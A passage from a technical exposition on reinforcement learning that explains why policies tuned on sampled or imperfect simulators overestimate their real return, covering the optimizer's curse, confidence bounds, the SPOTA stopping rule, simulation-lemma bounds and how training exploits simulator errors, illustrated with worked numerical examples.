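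In *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, Mak, Morton and Wood (1999) explain the bias as the result of "inside information". A policy for the whole distribution has to hedge against every environment that might come up, whereas a policy for n environments only has to suit those n. With n = 1, there is nothing to hedge against. The operator who practises on a single machine scores 20 or 8 with equal probability, for an average of 14. This is the average she would earn if she knew in advance which kind of machine she was about to run.

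Mak and colleagues also prove that the bias never grows when n does. Take n + 1 environments and leave out each one in turn, which gives n + 1 overlapping sets of n. A policy's average over all n + 1 environments equals the mean of its averages over these sets. The best policy for all of them together can't beat the mean of the best scores on each set separately, because each set may have its own best policy. Every set is a random draw of n environments, so its best score has expectation E[max A_n], and therefore

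E[max A_{n+1}] ≤ E[max A_n].

### Bias and suboptimality add up

The bias compares the best score with the best policy's true average. The operator, though, will run the policy she chose, π̂, which may not be the best one. Since π̂ has the highest score, A_n(π̂) = max A_n, and adding and subtracting max A gives

E[A_n(π̂) − A(π̂)] = (E[max A_n] − max A) + (max A − E[A(π̂)]).

The expected overestimate is thus the simulation optimization bias plus the expected suboptimality of the chosen policy π̂ over the source distribution, and neither term can be negative. The target is a fresh draw from the same distribution, so the expected return of π̂ there is A(π̂), and this sum is also the expected overestimate in the target.

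With two machines the operator picks always-fast three times in four and always-slow otherwise, so her policy truly averages 11.06, or 1.02 less than always-fast. Her score is too high by 0.96 + 1.02 = 1.98 in expectation. Other sample sizes give these figures, which are rounded:

| Machines drawn | Bias | Expected suboptimality | Expected overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 2.04 | 3.96 |
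| 2 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

A larger sample of machines never increases the expected bias, but it can increase the expected overestimate. In this example, the bias keeps falling as the sample grows, but the overestimate doubles between four machines and five. If one machine out of four is unbreakable, always-fast scores 8.13, just enough for the operator to keep it. If one out of five is unbreakable, it scores 7.33 and she wrongly drops it. The overestimate rises here because she has only two policies and two kinds of machine, and it still generally falls as the sample grows.

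The formula assumes that training finds the highest-scoring policy. If training finds a lower-scoring one, the expected overestimate falls by the expected difference in scores. Picking a policy at random, without using the scores, gives an expected overestimate of zero, however bad the policy is.

### The optimizer's curse

Several fields found this bias separately. According to Muratore and colleagues, Hobbs and Hepenstal proved in a 1989 Water Resources Research paper that linear programs are optimistically biased whenever the estimated coefficients of their objective contain errors, even if those errors are zero on average. Mak and colleagues studied stochastic programs, in which a planner has to decide before some uncertain quantity, such as tomorrow's demand, becomes known. They minimised costs, so the bias made their cost estimates too low. In a problem about capacity for a telecommunications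 network, the best plans for samples of 1,000 scenarios had an average cost of 9.22 on those same samples. They then averaged 30 such plans into one and tested it on 100,000 new scenarios, where it cost 9.98. The estimate from the original samples was therefore about 8% too low.

The name "optimizer's curse" comes from decision analysis, the formal comparison of options such as ways of developing an oil field. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a manager who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, she should expect to be disappointed. When the options are equally good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the expected disappointment, measured in standard deviations of the estimates, depends only on the number of options. It is 0.85 for three options, 1.03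 for four and 1.54 for ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about two for thirty.

An agent may compare far more policies than that. Suppose it scores 1,000 policies that all have a true average return of 10, and each policy's return varies between environments with a standard deviation of 5. Over 25 environments, the standard deviation of a score is 5/√25 = 1. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 13.2 but averages only 10 in new environments. With 2,500 environments, the winner scores about 10.3. The bias is ten times smaller with a hundred times as many environments because the noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of environments. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) finds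 that the bias in running totals grows with the square root of the number of observations, so the first quarter of the observations generates half of the total bias.

In that example the forecast is badly wrong, but choosing that policy loses no return, since no other policy was better. That changes when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler took three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ, and estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The article's figures for the expected disappointment were wrong because of an error in their simulation model, and their *Correction to* the article (2007) gives the right ones.

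| Separation Δ | Original figure | Corrected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

To within about 0.01, the original figures equal the simulation optimization bias, which is the highest estimate minus the true value of the best option, averaged over many trials. The original simulation seems to have compared the estimate with the best option rather than the chosen one. The difference between the two columns is the expected suboptimality. At Δ = 1, for instance, the manager picks the middle option about 22% of the time and loses 1, and picks the worst about 5% of the time and loses 2, for an expected loss of 0.32. For well-separated options, most of the disappointment comes from this suboptimality, which the original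 figures leave out.

The proof in Ben-Haim (2019), *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, uses the same argument. It replaces the chosen option's true value with the best option's true value, which drops the suboptimality, and then shows that the chosen option's estimated value is on average at least as high as the best option's true value.

#### Errors that policies share

The figure of 13.2 applies when the scores of the 1,000 policies are independent. In training they usually aren't, because all the policies run in the same n environments. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options. The estimate for each is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher one is too high on average. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time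 and too low half the time, so picking the higher one adds no bias.

An easy set of training environments raises most policies' scores together and makes the forecast of return too high, but a hard set can just as easily make it too low. Picking the best-scoring policy adds an upward bias because luck helps some policies more than others. Two neural networks with nearly the same weights behave almost identically, so luck affects their scores in nearly the same way, and including both in the comparison adds almost nothing to the bias.

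#### Correcting the score

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior expectation. If the policies' true averages vary with standard deviation τ, the scores have noise with standard deviation σ, and both are normally distributed, the Bayesian adjustment multiplies each score's distance from the overall mean by τ²/(τ² + σ²). For 1,000 equally good policies τ is zero, so every score moves all the way back to 10. Smith and Winkler show that choosing by these adjusted values removes the curse. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the distributions. A hierarchical analysis partly avoids this problem by estimating τ from the scores themselves. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that both Smith and Winkler's article and a similar one from the following year took this approach.

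With a simulator, the operator can remove the entire selection term more easily by drawing new environments after training and rescoring the chosen policy on them. These environments were not used to choose the policy, so the new average is an unbiased estimate of A(π̂). Rescoring does not improve the policy, and the bias returns if she uses the new scores to choose again among several policies.

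### A bound for a finite set of policies

The bias is an average over draws, so to limit the overestimate in a single training run, we need a bound that holds with high probability for all the policies at once. Suppose the agent chooses from a finite set Π of policies and every return lies between 0 and V_max (for the machine, V_max is 20).

For one fixed policy, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that its average over n independent environments misses its true average by t or more:

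P(|A_n(π) − A(π)| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/V_max²).

The chance that at least one policy in Π misses by that much is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most |Π| times as large. Setting 2|Π| exp(−2nt²/V_max²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for t gives

t = V_max √(ln(2|Π|/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's score is within t of its true expected return over the source distribution. This includes whichever policy scores best, so its score overestimates its return by at most t. Its return is at most 2t below that of the truly best policy, because its own score may be t too high while the best policy's score is t too low.

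With a million policies, 1,000 environments and δ = 0.05, the margin t is 0.094 V_max. For a single policy it is 0.043 V_max, so choosing among a million roughly doubles the margin. A trillion policies would raise it only to 0.125 V_max, because the margin depends on the number of policies only through its logarithm. Halving the margin requires four times as many environments.

#### Why it fails for neural networks

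Muratore and colleagues used a small network by current standards, with two layers of 16 units. For a task with eight state variables and two actions, it has 450 adjustable numbers. If each takes up 32 bits, the network can represent 2 to the power of 14,400 policies, and the logarithm of that is nearly 10,000. With 1,000 environments, the bound is then 2.2 V_max, which is uninformative because no return can be higher than V_max. Lowering the bound to 0.1 V_max would take about 500,000 environments, or about 1.1 billion for a network with a million weights.

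The bound is this loose because it counts each setting of the weights as a separate chance for a lucky score, even though most settings are similar to one another and training visits only a tiny share of them.

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid counting. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The engineer specifies a probability distribution over policies, the prior, before seeing the training environments. Training then produces a second distribution, the posterior, and the bound applies to the average return of policies drawn from it. In place of ln|Π| stands the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, set out a version that, with a standard simplification, gives a margin of

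V_max √((KL + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)).

For 1,000 environments and δ = 0.05, a KL of 10 gives a bound of 0.093 V_max regardless of network size, about the same as for the million policies. A KL of 1,000 gives a nearly useless bound of 0.71 V_max. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the approach helps most when there are very many policies but the good ones lie close together, because the posterior can then concentrate on them while the KL stays small.

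Until recently, such bounds were too loose for reinforcement learning in practice. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how the bounds depend on the discount rate γ. Earlier bounds grew in proportion to 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million at γ = 0.99, while the paper's bound grows as 1/(1 − γ), which is 100. The new bound also accounts for the dependence between successive steps of an episode, using the time it takes for the starting state to stop having much influence. If engineers underestimate that time, the bound will be tighter than is justified. The researchers used the bound in training four simulated robots and obtained informative lower limits on return, which tightened as the policies improved. Performance was close to that of the ordinary algorithm.

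Those guarantees cover only new episodes in the same environment, so they don't apply to a robot with different friction. For a guarantee to cover new environments, each environment has to count as one observation, so a million episodes in ten simulators give a sample size of only ten.

Tasdighi and colleagues run a trained policy for a limited number of evaluation episodes. They split these into portions and use the earlier ones to build the prior for the later ones, which keeps KL small. A simpler version of the same principle applies to fresh environments. For one trained policy and 1,000 new environments, the one-sided Hoeffding inequality gives a margin of 0.039 V_max at 95% confidence, regardless of the network's size.

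### A catapult on Mars or Venus

To illustrate the bias, Muratore and colleagues imagine someone sitting in a catapult that is about to fire straight up, on Venus with probability 0.7 and on Mars with probability 0.3. The passenger can adjust only the extension of the spring, θ, and wants to fly as low as possible. The height is

h = k(θ − x)²/(2mg),

where m is the mass, 1 kilogram, and the stiffness k, the gravity g and the spring's offset x depend on the planet. A setting of 0.5 metres would keep the passenger on the ground on Mars, and 1.5 metres would do so on Venus. Without knowing the planet, the best setting is about 1.25 metres, for an expected height of 30.1 metres.

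The passenger doesn't know the probabilities and tunes the spring on 30 simulated planets. On average, 21 of them are Venus. If 24 are Venus, the best setting for the sample is 1.33 metres and the forecast height is 22.5 metres, but the true expected height for that setting is 31.4 metres. If 18 are Venus, the forecast is 35.2 metres and the true expected height is 31.5 metres. The forecast can therefore be too low, which is optimistic, or too high, but the optimistic errors are larger. Over all possible samples, the forecast averages 0.911 metres less than the true optimum. This is the simulation optimization bias, with the sign reversed because a lower height is better.

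Muratore and colleagues describe the 0.911 metres as how much higher the shot will be in reality, but this leaves out the expected suboptimality of the tuned setting, which is 0.92 metres under the parameters in their paper. The passenger should therefore expect to fly 1.83 metres higher than the simulator's forecast. The two terms are nearly equal because, when the average return is a smooth curve with a single peak, errors in the sample raise the apparent peak by about as much as they lower the true return of the chosen setting.

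### SPOTA

An engineer can't calculate the bias for a real robot, because that would require the best policy for the whole distribution. Muratore and colleagues estimate the suboptimality of a trained policy instead, and use the estimate to decide when to stop training. Their algorithm is called SPOTA, for Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment. In each round, it

1. draws a set of simulators at random, five in the first round, and trains a candidate policy on them;
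2. draws a fresh set of simulators, starts from the candidate and trains a reference policy on the new set, and does this 20 times with 20 different sets;
3. runs the candidate and each reference policy in the simulators on which that reference policy trained, with the same starting states and noise for both, and records how much more the reference policy earns in each simulator;
4. computes an upper confidence limit for the mean of these differences;
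5. stops if the limit is below a threshold, and otherwise begins another round with more simulators.

Each reference policy is tested on the simulators it was optimized for, which the candidate has never seen. If each reference is the best possible policy for its own set, its expected advantage over the candidate equals the candidate's suboptimality plus the simulation optimization bias. The advantage therefore overestimates the candidate's suboptimality on average, which is the safe direction, and the excess shrinks as the sets grow.

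SPOTA computes the confidence limit with the bootstrap. It draws 1,000 new samples from the recorded differences, with replacement, and computes the mean of each. The limit is twice the original mean minus the 5th percentile of the new means. The procedure resembles the one in Bayraksan and Morton (2005), *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, which puts a confidence interval on the suboptimality of a plan by solving about 30 sampled problems. Comparing both solutions on the same samples makes the interval much narrower. On the four test problems of Mak and colleagues, independent samples would have needed to be 17 to 4,100 times as large to give an equally narrow interval.

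Reinforcement learning weakens the guarantee because training finds a good policy but not necessarily the best one. A reference policy may therefore perform worse than the candidate even in the simulator it was trained in. When this happens, SPOTA looks for another reference policy that does better in that simulator and, if there is none, sets the difference in performance to zero. Weak reference policies still make the candidate look better than it is.

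SPOTA tests one candidate per round and keeps the first that passes, which favors candidates whose estimates are low by chance. If each round has a 5% risk of a false pass, the risk over ten independent rounds could reach 40%. The bootstrap also treats all the differences as independent, although several involve the same reference policy, which can make the limit too low. The home advantage of the reference policies works against both errors, but nobody has shown that it outweighs them.

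The method also takes a lot of computation, since each round trains 21 policies to deploy one. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that using all the simulators to train a single policy would probably make that policy more robust, but this would leave no other policies to compare it with.

#### The two robots

The SPOTA experiments used two small machines. The Ball-Balancer tilts a plate with two motors to bring a ball to rest at the centre, and the Cart-Pole moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. The thresholds were 50 points of return for the Ball-Balancer and 60 for the Cart-Pole, and the final policies passed with limits of 46 and 55. For scale, the highest possible discounted return on the Ball-Balancer is about 865.

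Each policy then ran on the hardware without further training, 40 times on the Ball-Balancer (five times from each of eight starting positions) and ten times on the Cart-Pole. Policies trained on a single simulator with the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation, but on the hardware they failed all but two Ball-Balancer trials and every Cart-Pole trial. Most of the policies trained on randomized simulators succeeded.

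These results strongly support randomization, but we can learn little from them about the simulation optimization bias. The manufacturer's values are a best guess rather than a random draw, and the real machines differed from them. Muratore and colleagues suspect the friction between ball and plate in one case and a worn plastic gear in the other, and both are shift. The trials also don't show that SPOTA's stopping rule helped, because EPOpt, which trains on the worst episodes and has no such rule, also transferred in most cases.

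### How systematic the overestimate is

Muratore and colleagues conclude from Jensen's inequality that a policy's performance in the target is "systematically overestimated". This is true on average over many draws of training environments, but not necessarily in a single draw. If the operator practises on five machines from her stock, her score is above the chosen policy's true average 50% of the time, equal to it 19% of the time and below it 31% of the time.

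The claim also depends on where the target comes from. The paper lists as limitations of SPOTA that the source distribution has to cover the target and that nobody can guarantee this for a real system. Even with coverage, the claim may not hold for a particular target. The operator who practises on two machines has an expected score of 13.04. If the machine she then gets has p = 0.8, her chosen policy earns 5.13 there on average, so the score is 7.9 too high. If the machine is unbreakable, the policy earns 17 and the score is 4.0 too low. Both machines are well within the source distribution, but only the mean of the two errors, 1.98, has to be positive.

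*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers et al., 2020) adds that the problem gets worse when the training data come from a different environment than the target. This is true if the target is harder for the policy than the training environments, but an easier target can cancel or reverse the bias. Jensen's inequality does not determine which happens.

In ordinary domain randomization, n is so large that little of this bias should remain after training. More of it comes from choices engineers make afterwards. A team might train 20 policies from different random seeds, try each on the robot ten times and report the best average. If the policies are equally good and the return varies between trials with a standard deviation of 300 points, each average has a standard deviation of 95, and the best of the 20 averages will overestimate the true return by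 about 177 points. Ten new trials of the winning policy would give an unbiased estimate.

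## How errors in the dynamics become errors in return

Testing a trained policy in newly drawn simulators removes the selection term, but it can't detect an error about the target that all the simulators share. A small one-step error can change the return a great deal. If the real machine has p = 0.9, the unbreakable simulator mispredicts only one fast step in ten, but it gives a return of 20 for always-fast instead of 6.90.

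### An exact formula for the error

Suppose the operator works fast on the unbreakable simulator for t steps and then switches permanently to the real machine. With t = 0 her return is 6.90. With one simulated step it is 1 + 0.95 × 6.90 = 7.55, with two it is 8.17, and as t grows it approaches 20. The total error of 13.10 is the sum of these increases, each of which comes from one more transition following the simulator's dynamics instead of the real ones.

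The same argument works for any policy π and any source k. Let v_0(s) be the return that π would earn in the target from state s onwards. If the agent takes action a in state s, using the source's dynamics for that one transition changes the expected value of the next state by

e_k(s, a) = Σ_{s'} [P_k(s' | s, a) − P_0(s' | s, a)] v_0(s').

This local error is positive where the source treats the policy better than the target does. A changed transition at step t affects only the rewards after it, so its discount is γ^(t+1). To add up the steps, let d_k(s, a) be the policy's occupancy in the source, which is the discounted share of time it spends taking action a in state s:

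d_k(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The sum of all the changes is then

V_k(π) − V_0(π) = γ/(1 − γ) × Σ_{s,a} d_k(s, a) e_k(s, a).

This is an equality, not a bound. *SPiDR* uses it under the name "telescoping lemma". Jamieson gives a matrix version in lecture slides for a University of Washington course and calls it the simulation lemma, but most other authors use that name for an inequality derived from the equality.

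The simulators with p = 1 and p = 0.8 are equally far from a real machine with p = 0.9, but the formula gives them very different errors in return for always-fast.

| | Source with p = 1 | Source with p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Local error while running | +0.69 | −0.69 |
| Occupancy of the running state | 1 | 0.21 |
| Source return minus target return | +13.10 | −2.73 |

The local error has size 0.1 × 6.90 in both simulators, and γ/(1 − γ) is 19 in both, so the errors in return differ only because the occupancies differ. An error in the policy's favour keeps the machine running, so the simulator makes the same error again at the next step. An error against the policy breaks the machine, and the simulator makes no further errors after a breakdown. The average return over the two simulators is therefore too high, even though one overestimates p by as much as the other underestimates it.

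The source and target can also swap roles in the formula, which then combines the occupancy in the target with the policy's values in the source. For the unbreakable simulator, this gives 19 × 0.345 × 0.1 × 20, which is again 13.10. Both versions contain P_0, so evaluating either one requires knowing something about the target.

### How training exploits the errors

The formula splits a policy's score in source k into its true return and an error:

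V_k(π) = V_0(π) + γ/(1 − γ) × Σ_{s,a} d_k(s, a) e_k(s, a).

Training maximises the sum of real return and error, so an increase in error counts as much as an equal increase in real return. The policy can't directly change the error for a given action in a given state, but it determines how often that action is taken in that state. Optimisation therefore shifts the policy's occupancy towards state-action pairs where the source is too favourable.

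Suppose the machine has two fast gears, and in reality both have p = 0.9. The simulator has p = 0.95 for gear A and p = 0.85 for gear B, so its errors average to zero. In simulation, gear A returns 10.26, working slowly returns 8 and gear B returns 5.19. Training therefore picks gear A, which returns 6.90 in reality. The simulator's underestimate for gear B does not offset its overestimate for gear A, because the trained policy never uses gear B and so has zero occupancy there.

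Selection bias also favors policies that benefit from chance errors, but it shrinks as the number of training environments grows. The simulator's error here is systematic, so a million more episodes in the same simulator would only make the agent more confident in gear A.

Researchers call this model exploitation. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the phrase became established after two papers from 2018 and 2019 on agents that train inside learned models, although control theorists had described similar failures in the 1990s. A learned model, often called a world model, is a neural network trained on data to simulate an environment. It is especially vulnerable to exploitation because its predictions can be badly wrong where it had little training data.

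Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined one such model, a simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The data file released with it holds 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, with no falls. A separate network predicts falls, but the released code trains it only on recorded states, so a policy in training can reach simulator-predicted states that this network was not trained on. Singh trained policies inside various versions of the simulator and tested them in a physics model of the robot. Every version that Singh trained from scratch produced policies that fell or stood still, including one that predicted the physics model's next state more accurately than the released version did. Singh also trained 18 copies of the released simulator a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 then predicted better than the original, both one step and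 eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced failing policies.

The formula for the error helps explain how better predictions can come with worse policies. A test on recorded data weights the errors by the occupancy of the policy that produced the data, whereas the predicted return of a new policy depends on the errors in the states that policy visits. Exploitation of model errors may not explain every failure, though. A policy that stands still isn't obviously exploiting a model error, and Singh built the physics model by hand and ran nothing on a real robot.

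#### When two environments rank policies differently

An inaccurate source still leads to the best choice of policy if all policies have the right order in it. Suppose each policy works fast with some fixed probability at each step. On machines with p = 1 and p = 0.95, a higher probability of working fast always gives a higher return, so the order of these policies is the same on both. An agent trained on the unbreakable simulator would therefore choose the best of them for a machine with p = 0.95, although its forecast of the return would be 9.7 too high. On a machine with p = 0.9, the order is reversed.

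*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines two sets of dynamics as exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another under the first set but a lower return under the second. The paper proves that this happens for any two sets of dynamics that do not rank all policies identically, provided that the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously and that neither set gives every policy the same return. The rankings therefore can't differ only because some policies tie under the training dynamics but not under the new ones. Considering only nearly optimal policies does not avoid the problem. But the theorem doesn't show that training will end up at an affected policy, and the difference in return between the two policies could be trivial.

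### The simulation lemma

An engineer who doesn't know P_0 may still assume it is within some distance of P_k. Let δ be the largest total variation distance between the source's and the target's next-state probabilities, over all states and actions. For p = 1 and p = 0.9, the L1 distance is |1 − 0.9| + |0 − 0.1| = 0.2, and δ is half of that, 0.1.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values v_0 lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Moving a share δ of the probability from the worst next state to the best can therefore change the expected value by at most δ/(1 − γ), which limits every local error. The occupancies add up to 1, so

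|V_k(π) − V_0(π)| ≤ γδ/(1 − γ)².

This is the classic simulation lemma. Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* to study how an agent should explore an unknown environment. Their version limited the error in each individual transition probability, and later authors used the distance between whole distributions instead.

*A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 steps for the machine. An error can occur at each of H steps, and each error can affect the rewards of another H steps. Errors in the reward function add to the bound only in proportion to H, because a wrong reward does not send the agent to the wrong state.

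For the unbreakable simulator, the lemma's bound on the error is 0.95 × 0.1/0.05² = 38. Every return lies between 0 and 20, so the error can't exceed 20 anyway and the bound is uninformative.

#### The tight version

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the looseness of the classic bound to how its proof accumulates errors. The proof adds another δ to the source's misplaced probability at every step. With δ = 0.1, the total reaches 1 after ten steps and 5 after fifty, even though misplaced probability can't exceed 1.

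Their proof instead tracks the overlap between the two state distributions. The overlap is the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities assigned to each state, and it equals 1 minus the total variation distance. The proof has four steps.

1. At the start, the source and target are in the same state, so the overlap is 1.
2. At each transition, at least a share 1 − δ of the existing overlap survives, because from any given state the two next-state distributions agree on at least that much.
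3. After t steps the overlap is therefore at least (1 − δ)^t.
4. The overlapping part earns the same expected reward in both environments. At worst, the rest earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the expected rewards at step t differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^t.

Adding up the discounted differences gives

|V_k(π) − V_0(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

For the unbreakable simulator, the bound is 20 − 6.90 = 13.10, which equals the true error. They match because always-fast on these two machines has the same structure as the pair of two-state environments that Lobel and Parr construct to prove that the bound cannot be improved. One environment stays in a rewarding state forever, and the other moves to a worthless state with probability δ per step. In the worst case, an error in the dynamics thus acts like an extra chance δ at each step that the episode ends.

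In terms of the horizon H, the classic bound is H(H − 1)δ, and the tight bound is that divided by 1 + (H − 1)δ. With H = 20, they compare as follows.

| L1 distance (2δ) | Classic bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 0.02 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 9.7 |
| 0.2 | 38 | 13.1 |
| 0.4 | 76 | 15.8 |

The classic and tight bounds are almost the same for very accurate simulators, because the classic bound is the linear approximation to the tight one near δ = 0. The tight bound never exceeds the maximum return, but it still allows large errors over long horizons.

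*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tight bound to derive a "safe horizon". Suppose a disagreement between source and target matters only if one policy's return is higher than another's by more than ε in the source and lower by more than ε in the target. The safe horizon is the longest horizon at which the distance δ alone rules this out. For ε = 1, the most an agent can earn in one step, it is H = 1 + 1/√δ. If δ is 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001, which few simulators of contact between a foot and the ground are likely to achieve.

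Short horizons are a common remedy. According to Luo and colleagues, some algorithms follow a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time because of the squared horizon. *Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a method that plans a short way ahead in a learned model, takes one action, then plans again. In thirty test episodes with a simulated two-link pendulum, predicted returns differed little from actual ones. The researchers suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning kept the policy from exploiting the model, but they add that models of other environments may be less accurate.

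### Averaging over several sources

For K equally weighted sources, the overestimate is the average of the separate errors:

A(π) − V_0(π) = (1/K) Σ_k [V_k(π) − V_0(π)].

The absolute error of the average is at most the average of the K bounds. Both of the operator's simulators have δ = 0.1, so the tight bound is 13.10 for each simulator and for their average. The actual errors are +13.10 and −2.73, which average to 5.19. The bound doesn't reflect this partial cancellation because it uses only distances, which have no sign.

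For a real machine with p ≈ 0.966, the errors cancel completely and the return equals the average, but the bound still allows an error of 11.5. Adding varied sources can thus improve a forecast without bringing any single source closer to the target, but only if some sources overestimate the policy's return and others underestimate it. Training also works against this cancellation, because it favours policies for which the errors add up to a large positive number.

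Errors that all the training environments share don't cancel. *SPiDR* reports an experiment in which a simulated toy car learned to drive under a simple model of its motion and then drove under a more realistic one that included tyre forces and motor dynamics. The researchers randomized a throttle parameter during training, widening its range in stages from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The trained policies broke the safety limit under the realistic model at every width. None of the training environments had realistic tyres, whatever the throttle value.

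### From value errors to suboptimality

So far the bounds concern one policy in two environments. They also limit the suboptimality of π̂, the policy with the highest average. Adding and subtracting the averages of π̂ and of π*, the best policy for the target, gives

V_0(π*) − V_0(π̂) = [V_0(π*) − A(π*)] + [A(π*) − A(π̂)] + [A(π̂) − V_0(π̂)].

The brackets correspond to the three terms in the inequality by Cho and colleagues. The middle one can't be positive, since π̂ has the highest average. If no policy's average is wrong by more than G, each of the outer brackets is at most G, so the suboptimality is at most 2G. Lobel and Parr give this argument for a single source, and the same argument works for an average. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses it with a G built from two kinds of error at each step. A "response error" occurs when the simulator gives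 the wrong reward for a given state, and a "state-displacement error" occurs when the simulated states have drifted away from the real ones.

For the operator, π̂ is always-fast and π* is always-slow. The training average for always-slow equals its return in the new environment, so the first bracket is zero. The middle bracket is 8 − 12.08 = −4.08 and the last is the overestimate of 5.19, so the suboptimality is 1.10. Training would choose the wrong policy only if the overestimate exceeded 4.08.

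An engineer who knows only that δ = 0.1 would get a much weaker guarantee. Doubling the tightest possible bound on value errors gives a suboptimality bound of 26.2, which is useless because it exceeds the maximum return.

### Measuring errors by how far they move the state

Total variation distance ignores how far apart the predicted and actual next states are, which is a serious drawback for robots. If a simulator predicts that a foot will land at exactly 1.000 metres and it lands at 1.001, the two next-state distributions do not overlap, so δ = 1. δ would also be 1 if the foot had landed several metres away.

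The Wasserstein distance, W, avoids this by measuring how far apart the outcomes are. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, here 0.001 metres. Using W to bound the difference in return requires assuming that nearby states have similar values. The Lipschitz constant L is the most that the value can change per unit of distance. The expected value of the next state then differs between source and target by at most L × W, and substituting this into the exact formula gives the bound.

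*SPiDR* derives it for costs instead of rewards. If C_k(π) is the expected discounted cost of a policy in source k and C_0(π) is its cost in the target, then

C_0(π) ≤ (1/K) Σ_k C_k(π) + γL/(1 − γ) × (1/K) Σ_k Σ_{s,a} d_k(s, a) W_k(s, a),

where W_k(s, a) is the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions of source k and the target. The same proof works for rewards, with L now the Lipschitz constant of the target's reward values and the inequality reversed:

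V_0(π) ≥ A(π) − γL/(1 − γ) × (1/K) Σ_k Σ_{s,a} d_k(s, a) W_k(s, a).

The overestimate is therefore at most the last term. Unlike the simulation lemma, this bound weights errors by the policy's occupancy, so errors in states the policy never visits don't count. For the machine, let the running and broken states be one unit apart. Then L is 6.90 and W is 0.1 for a fast step in either simulator. The correction is 13.10 for the unbreakable simulator and 2.73 for the other, which averages to 7.92. This is well below the simulation lemma's 13.10. It is still above the true overestimate of 5.19 because the bound adds the sizes of the two errors and ignores their signs.

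The bound depends heavily on L. For a walking robot, L is small on flat ground, where a millimetre's change in position makes little difference, but it may be very large at the edge of a step, where the same change can make the robot fall. Neither L nor W is known before deployment, so SPiDR's training algorithm replaces their product with an estimate from the simulators.

#### A safety limit with no room for error

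The paper also constructs the example mentioned earlier, in which domain randomization breaks a safety limit even though every simulator is arbitrarily close to reality. The agent starts in a state with two actions. Each action leads to either an "active" state, which gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step forever, or an "idle" state, which gives neither. The two actions differ only in their probability of reaching the active state.

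| | Simulators | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1/2 + ε | 1/2 + 2ε |
| Action 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 + ε |

Reaching the active state incurs a total cost of γ/(1 − γ), which is 19 when γ = 0.95. The limit on expected cost is 19 × (1/2 + ε), or 9.69 when ε = 0.01. Action 1 has a simulated cost of exactly 9.69, so it meets the limit, and training chooses it because it earns more reward. Its real cost is 9.88, which exceeds the limit. Action 2 has a real cost of 9.69, so it would have been safe, but any mixture of the two actions would have been unsafe.

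The failure in this example comes from an error that all the simulators share, combined with a limit set exactly at the simulated cost of the preferred action. Averaging over different environments and the choice of weights play no part, because the simulators are identical. The real cost exceeds the limit by only 19ε, which shrinks to zero as the simulators improve. With ε = 0.01, a limit of 9.9 would have made action 1 safe. The example shows that a small error in the dynamics can break a hard limit, but not that it can cause a large unexpected cost.

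The Wasserstein bound would have prevented the violation. The correction is 19ε for both actions, or 0.19 when ε = 0.01. Adding it raises the simulated cost to 9.88 for action 1, which is above the limit, and to 9.69 for action 2, which is still allowed.

### Learning simulators that are accurate where policies go

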